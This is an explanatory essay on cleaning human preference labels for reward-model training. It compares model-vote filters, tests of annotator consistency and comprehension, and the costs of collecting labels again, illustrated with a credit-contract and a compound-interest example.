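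For the tests, Pan and colleagues kept 5% of the original ratings as the trusted set and flipped some of the others at rates that varied by answer. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the test ratings that the reward model's predictions explain. A negative R² means the predictions are worse than always predicting the average. TrainRef is an earlier method that also uses trusted ratings.

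| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| TrainRef | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Estimating a separate error rate for each answer matters a great deal. When Pan and colleagues used a single rate for the whole data set instead, R² on HelpSteer fell from 0.34 to 0.10. However, CleanRM had a higher average absolute error on HelpSteer than the best competing method, at 0.163 compared with 0.076.

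In both sets of experiments, "wrong" ratings are those the researchers flipped, and "trusted" or "clean" ratings are those they left unchanged. The original ratings may already reflect misunderstandings, which both methods would learn to reproduce. CleanRM could correct misunderstandings only if the people who supplied the trusted ratings had understood the answers better than the other annotators did.

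### Agreement with models

None of these methods uses a record of who gave each label, so they don't check whether an annotator is consistent. They also don't check what she understood. If four of six reward models score the other answer higher, an annotator will lose her label even if she labels the same pair identically ten times and can explain both answers. Someone who clicks at random will keep about half of her labels.

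The same problem affects how researchers score the filters. Suppose a data set contains 50 labels for answers that are plainly wrong and 200 from annotators who had good reasons to prefer a short answer. The reward models in the committee favor long answers, so they vote against all 250. A chatbot trained on the remaining labels makes fewer errors and writes longer answers. If the reward model that scores the chatbot also favors long answers, both changes raise its score, and researchers can't tell from the average reward how much of the gain came from removing errors.

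Yeh and Li's scoring model was not one of the six that voted, and they repeated the scoring with two others. Removal by majority vote beat the original data in seven of the eight repeat tests. However, one of the two extra models comes from the same QRM series as one of the six voting models. Different reward models may also favor similar opinions. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared reward models' scores on opinion questions with the answers of demographic groups, and found that the ranking of groups by how closely they matched the model was about the same for every model studied.

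PrefCleanBench uses GPT-4o, with the same instructions, as both a filter and the judge of the win-tie rate. Using the same model in both roles evidently doesn't guarantee a good score, since the GPT-4o filter's win-tie rate when it removed labels was only 49% on Anthropic-HH and 47% on HelpSteer2. The majority vote's success is harder to interpret, because its filter and its average reward both come from models built for the same purpose.

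A large reward gap is also weak evidence that people agree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models predict similar gaps whether annotators disagree or mostly agree on a pair, even when the models are trained on every annotator's label. Lin and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave more consistent verdicts over 12 repeats on pairs with larger gaps. Its verdicts were unanimous for more than half of the pairs in the fifth with the largest gaps, compared with fewer than 40% in the fifth with the smallest. But this measures GPT-4's consistency, which may differ from people's.

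New human judgments could settle much of this, but few exist. Yeh and Li had people compare 50 pairs of chatbot answers from Anthropic-HH, before and after removal by majority vote. They report high agreement with GPT-4o but don't give the figure. This supports using GPT-4o as a judge on one data set, but it doesn't show whether the removed labels were wrong. Yeh and Li acknowledge that without a known right answer, they can't measure how many errors a filter misses or how many sound labels it discards. For SelectiveRM, another chatbot called DeepSeek-V3 judged whether the finished models were safe.

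### Whose labels a vote removes

Yeh and Li also warn that automatic cleaning may remove minority viewpoints. They don't break down the removed labels by annotator, and for most data sets nobody could, because little information exists about who labeled them, as *Rejected Dialects* (2025) notes. That paper reports that reward models are biased against African American Language. If the models in a committee share this bias, they will tend to vote against an annotator who prefers an answer in that dialect, even if she understands it well.

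*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) uses model disagreement for the opposite purpose. To train a reward model for a minority group, its method compares the group's labels with the scores of a general reward model and keeps only the labels that conflict with those scores, about a third to a half of the total. The paper treats these as the group's distinctive preferences, while a cleaning filter built on the same general model would treat many of them as errors, and the disagreement alone can't show which description is right.

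### Plain mislabeling

Model votes are probably good at catching obvious mistakes. The six committee members score between 90% and 95% on RewardBench, a benchmark whose creators removed wrong labels by hand, so they can usually recognize a clearly better answer. If each model misjudged about 10% of clear cases and their errors were independent, all six would reject a correct label about once in a million cases. Shared biases make the true rate higher, but a unanimous vote against a label is still strong evidence when one answer is garbled or unrelated to the prompt.

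On Anthropic-HH, flipping the labels after a unanimous vote raised the average reward to 6.84, while removing them raised it only to 6.28. One would expect this if many of the annotators had picked the wrong answer. Experiments with artificially flipped ratings also show that automatic methods can undo much of the damage from ratings known to be wrong.

An outside committee may catch a misunderstanding that consistency tests miss. If all six models had learned that missed payments damage a credit record, they would vote against the 576 labels for answer B in the phone-contract example. Of these labels, 528 come from annotators who overlooked the damage and 48 from annotators who understood it and preferred B anyway. The vote would remove all 576, because the labels are identical and the models have no information about what each annotator knew.

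## Deciding which labels to keep, discard or collect again

A developer who knew what each annotator had understood could drop the 528 labels from people who overlooked the damage to the customer's credit record and keep the 48 from people who understood answer B and preferred it anyway. Developers need to test both understanding and consistency, because a choice can pass either test and fail the other.

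### Four kinds of label

The table lists a proposed treatment for each combination of results. These treatments follow from Bernheim's argument and the evidence on consistency, but they are not an established method. A developer would have to test whether they improve a reward model.

| | No misunderstanding shown | Misunderstanding shown |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Keep | Discard |
| Inconsistent | Keep all the labels as a real conflict | Keep only the labels she gave when she understood |

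If an annotator picks A every time the comparison is repeated and can say what each answer would lead to, the developer keeps her labels.

An annotator who never notices the warning about credit records may pick B every time. Her labels pass every consistency test, but the developer should discard them because she judged B without knowing about the warning. If he can afford it, he can point out the warning neutrally and ask her to choose again.

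Suppose instead that she picks B when the warning comes at the end of a long paragraph and A when it comes at the top. After choosing B, she wrongly says that the customer's credit record would be unaffected. A consistency filter would drop both labels, but the developer keeps her label for A and drops only the one for B, because she held a false belief when she chose it. The developer's own opinion that A is better, or that one display looks clearer, would not justify keeping only the label for A.

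If a labeler's choice depends on which answer comes first, but she can describe both answers accurately, the developer hasn't shown that either label is a mistake. The developer keeps both labels, which trains the reward model toward a tie, or leaves the pair unranked if she says she can't compare the answers.

The rule treats a label as sound until there is evidence of a misunderstanding, so the results depend on how hard the developer looks for that evidence. A developer with no comprehension questions or log of what annotators read would keep every label, including those from random clicks.

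### One choice, 100 people

An invented example shows how much the choice of rule can matter. A hundred people choose between $20 now and the proceeds of $10 invested at 6% a day, compounded daily, for 15 days. They then choose again, with the investment described only as "$24 in 15 days". In the first choice, someone who forgets about compounding expects only $19 from the investment, so she takes the $20. Everyone also takes a short test on compound interest, and 60 fail.

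| Choice under complex description | Choice under clear description | People | Failed the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | Investment | 30 | 10 |
| Cash | Cash | 20 | 5 |
| Cash | Investment | 45 | 40 |
| Investment | Cash | 5 | 5 |

The next table shows what a developer would conclude under four rules. The fitted difference is the investment's score minus the score for cash.

| Labels used | Number of labels | Investment's share | Fitted difference |
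|---|---|---|---|
| Complex description only | 100 | 35% | −0.62 |
| All | 200 | 55% | 0.20 |
| All, except from people who switched | 100 | 60% | 0.41 |
| All, except complex labels from people who failed the test | 140 | 68% | 0.75 |

Most preference data sets resemble the first row, because annotators see each answer only as the chatbot wrote it. In that row, cash wins by 65 votes to 35, but 45 of the 65 people who chose cash changed their choice when they saw the payoff. They hadn't understood what they were turning down, so their votes don't justify training the reward model to rank cash first.

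Using all the labels gives the investment a 55% share, the average of 35% under the complex description and 75% under the clear one. This treats labels from the two descriptions as equally good evidence, and the result depends on how many the developer collected under each. With three labels from the complex description for every one from the clear description, the investment's share would be 45%, and most labels would again favor cash.

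Dropping everyone who switched leaves 50 people, 30 of whom chose the investment. Dropping them assumes that people who switch want the same things as people who don't, and Goldin and Reck's pension data give reason to doubt that. It also discards 50 choices that people made after seeing what the investment pays, and keeps 15 complex labels from people who failed the test.

Dropping only the complex labels of people who failed the test removes 45 votes for cash and 15 for the investment, leaving the investment with 95 of the remaining 140. This assumes that the test detects the misunderstanding that affected the choice, and that people who fail it can still follow the clear description, which requires no calculation. The rule doesn't automatically favor the investment. Five people switched to cash, perhaps because they had overestimated the growth, and the developer keeps their clear labels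 for cash. He also keeps both labels from the five people who switched to the investment but passed the test. They may object to earning interest or have made a careless mistake on one label.

Fifteen people failed the test but made the same choice twice. By Bernheim's definition they made no mistake, because their misunderstanding didn't change what they chose. Keeping their complex labels would give the investment 105 of 155 votes, which is also 68%, so whether to keep them hardly matters here. It matters more when the developer has no clear label for comparison, because he then can't tell whether a misunderstanding changed the choice.

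Removing people instead of labels would have a much larger effect. If the developer dropped everyone who failed the test, only 80 labels would remain and the investment's share would fall to 56%. In this example, when people know from the clear description what the investment pays, 83% of those who misunderstood compound interest choose it, compared with 63% of those who passed the test.

People who passed the test still count more toward the 68%, because they contribute two labels each and those who failed contribute one. Weighting each person equally raises the share to 72.5%.

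### Giving annotators better information

When label quality falls too low, developers commonly retrain annotators or filter out the poor labels, according to *Users as Annotators* (2025). Filtering is cheaper, but it leaves fewer labels on the subjects annotators find hardest. A developer can instead collect those labels again after describing the answers more clearly or, as Liang and colleagues did, after showing evaluators a simulated outcome.

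*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) tested whether better-informed annotators improve a reward model. The same annotators labeled three similar sets of comparisons. For the first set, they saw only the conversation and the two answers. For the second, they also saw guidelines and notes on the task, such as how subjective or controversial it was. For the third, they could also use search engines and leading language models. All three sets of labels improved the team's initial reward model. The gain was 1.1 points with the guidelines and notes, and 3.2 points with the full set of tools. Reward models trained on the three sets beforehand had scored within 0.6 points of one another, so differences between the sets could explain much of the 1.1-point gain but not the 3.2-point gain.

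An annotator who looks up how missed payments affect credit is less likely to misjudge answer B. But if she asks a language model which answer is better, she may just copy its opinion. The reward model's score could improve either way.

Annotators' explanations of their choices help show what they understood. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a preference data set whose annotators completed ten practice tasks and later wrote reasons for 28% of their annotations. The team mostly responded to poor work with more guidance, but removed over 350 annotators who failed several checks. The team used the written reasons to check quality, but such reasons could also reveal specific misunderstandings. For example, an annotator who writes "B is easier because you just stop paying" has probably missed the warning.

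### Training people to follow a rule

Annotators who understand both options may still judge them in a way the developer didn't expect. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025, revised 2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested whether they could change how people turn what they want into a label.

Participants learned a game in which a vehicle crosses a grid. Moving loses points, collecting coins gains points, reaching the destination gains 50, and hitting a sheep loses 50. Participants then compared pairs of short paths, most of them three moves long. A person could judge a path by its score so far, which the paper calls partial return, or by the best final score still possible, which in this game gives the same ranking as the paper's measure of regret. A detour to collect a coin may have the higher score so far, while a path toward the destination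 has the higher possible final score. Learning from such labels requires an assumption about which rule people use, and an algorithm can learn the wrong goal if that assumption is wrong.

The team tried three interventions: displaying the relevant figures beside each path, teaching people to calculate the figures and having them practice with feedback, and changing only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The table shows the share of labels that matched each rule, first in the control group and then in the intervention group.

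| Intervention | Score so far | Best possible final score |
|---|---|---|
| Figures displayed | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, different game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| New question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Showing the figures worked for both rules, but it requires each path's true score, which developers normally don't know. Training in the same game also worked for both. The new question helped only with the score so far.

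Changing a question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, the team asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get people to judge a path by how well it turned out, including luck. Instead, their labels shifted significantly toward reflecting the quality of the decisions. Developers should check whether a new question encourages annotators to judge advice by its results or by how sensible it was at the time.

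Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether training carries over to new tasks by teaching people a rule in the delivery game and then collecting labels in a space game with different scores. Training on the score so far carried over, but training on the best possible final score, the harder rule, did not. The researchers suspect that learning the harder rule and then a second game tired people out. Those participants found it harder to focus, and rated their ability to work out the figures at 4.6 out of 7, compared with 6.0 for the easier rule. Training on the harder rule also had less room to improve the labels, because the control group already followed that rule 73% of the time.

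An algorithm can learn the wrong goal even from labels that match the rule. In the original game, the algorithm performed poorly when it learned from people trained on the score so far. The team attributes this at least partly to having too few comparisons between finished and unfinished paths. In the space game, the algorithm learned better from people trained on the best possible final score, even though their labels matched the rule no better than before. The training groups had only ten people each, so chance may explain some of these results.

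The findings may matter little for ordinary chatbot training, which usually compares single answers. According to the paper, differences between the rules largely disappear in that setting, and the interventions are likely to be more useful for tasks with many steps.

### When training dictates the answer

Training people to compare paths by the score so far tells them which path to call better, whereas a lesson on compound interest tells them what an investment will pay and leaves them to decide whether it is worth the wait. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aim to change how people express their preferences without changing what they want. Their approach is easier to defend in a game whose designers have told everyone what each event is worth. Annotators have no such agreed values for chatbot answers, so teaching them a rule for choosing between answers may replace their preferences instead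 of helping to express them.

The experiment gives some evidence of this. Trained participants rated how often they agreed with the rule they were taught, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for the rule about the best possible final score and 4.2 for the rule about the score so far. In the space game, the averages were 6.6 and 4.8. Training changed labels most when it taught the rule that people found less convincing, so some of their labels probably recorded the rule rather than their own view.

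A developer can look for the same problem by testing what annotators know before and after training and asking them whether they agree with their new labels. Training has improved their understanding if they can better predict the consequences of an answer and they stand by their choices. If they have learned nothing new but choose as the instructions told them to, the training has dictated their answers. Both kinds of training can raise consistency, so a developer can't use higher consistency to tell them apart.

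Telling annotators which label to give is reasonable when the developer has already decided what counts as a good answer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes a DeepMind project in which annotators judged whether a chatbot had broken rules such as "Do not offer financial advice". Training all annotators to apply that rule the same way makes sense because the developer only wants to know whether an answer complies.

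The same paper describes an Anthropic project that mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. The researchers didn't filter workers by agreement, though they banned a few for very poor work. They hoped varied data would be worth as much as a smaller, more carefully checked set. Teaching the workers a single definition of "helpful" might have made their labels more consistent, but the researchers would have learned less about what the workers found helpful.

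### What the checks cost

A developer has to plan for both tests before collecting labels. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and preferably in a different session. In their example, five annotators rate 2,000 items each at 50 cents an item. Repeating 5% adds 500 ratings, or $250, to the $5,000 budget.

Each annotator in this example gets 100 repeats. At a repeat rate of 5%, someone who labels only 100 items would get five, which is too few to judge her reliability. She would have to label 300 to 400 items to reach the 15 to 20 repeats that the paper recommends.

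Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest writing a second version of 10% to 15% of items and showing the two versions to different annotators. This needs no extra labels, but it shows only whether the wording changes the totals. To find the five people who switched to cash in the investment example, the developer must have the same people judge both versions, ideally days apart. The complex version should usually come first, because people who have seen the clear version may remember the consequences.

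Writing the second versions is probably the larger expense. The paper estimates two to four hours of skilled work for 1,000 pairs. That is less than 15 seconds per pair, which seems far too little time to write and check two texts with the same meaning.

A reworded item must not add anything new. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of asking whether a response is "accurate" and then whether it is "accurate and complete", which adds a second criterion. Clear descriptions of chatbot answers can also add something new. Moving a warning about credit damage from the last line of answer B to the top changes only the presentation, but adding a warning that B never included gives the annotator new information. If she then changes her label, the second label may be better, but the change doesn't show that she misread the answer.

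Comprehension questions should come after the choice, because a question about credit records would alert the annotator to the warning. Someone also has to check the answer to each question, so a question takes more work to prepare than a repeat.

Screening people by comprehension can be expensive too. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed the data of 19 of 49 participants in the training experiment and 33 of 60 in the question experiment because they scored poorly on a test about the game or preferred a path that ended in the worst possible outcome. Participants in the question experiment received $3.75 each, so if the team paid all 60, it spent about $8.33 for each of the 27 whose data it kept.

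With only 5% of items repeated, a developer can't sort every label into one of the four cases, but he can estimate how often each problem occurs for a given annotator or type of prompt and spend money where it will help most. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 labels concern contracts, and comprehension questions show that annotators misunderstand most of those answers but few of the others. Collecting those labels again at 50 cents each would cost $500 and require writing clearer descriptions. Discarding them would cost nothing but would leave the reward model with no human judgments about contracts.

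### Strict filters and hard prompts

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that strict thresholds can exclude useful labels as well as noise. Hard prompts lose a larger share of their labels than easy ones, because even careful annotators are less consistent on them. Suppose 10% of prompts are hard, and annotators who label a pair twice give matching labels 95% of the time on easy prompts and 60% on hard ones. If the developer keeps only matching labels, hard prompts fall to 6.6% of the remaining data. Collecting three labels and requiring all of them to match reduces that to 4.6%.

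Requiring different annotators to agree can also remove many samples, even when the annotators are highly educated. *Omni-Reward* (2025) had a small group of PhD students judge answers by written criteria. It removed 15% of the samples because the annotators couldn't agree on the better answer, and another 23% because their criteria were too vague or too specific.

Developers disagree about whether hard examples are worth keeping. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) keeps only prompts on which a group of four models fails to reach a consensus, on the grounds that these are especially informative. *R3* (2025) removes both hard and easy examples. It first cuts about 20,000 examples to 14,000 by dropping those whose predicted score differs from the recorded one. It then produces a smaller set of about 4,000 by dropping those that a small model scores correctly five times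 out of five.

The best evidence for leaving out hard examples comes from *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025), which found that these examples lowered the performance of all four models tested, on both data sets. Excluding them produced most of the benefit, and showing the model easy examples first made little difference.

Hard examples did more harm on the data set known to contain wrong labels, which suggests that mislabeling explains part of the harm. But they also lowered performance on the cleaner data set, so mislabeling may not be the whole explanation. The study measured difficulty by a model's loss, which can also be high for an easy example with the wrong label.

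Comprehension questions can help separate hard prompts from bad labels. If annotators understood both answers and still disagreed, their labels record a real conflict and the developer should keep them. If they didn't understand the answers, the developer should first try collecting the labels again with clearer information, because discarding them would also remove a disproportionate share of hard prompts.
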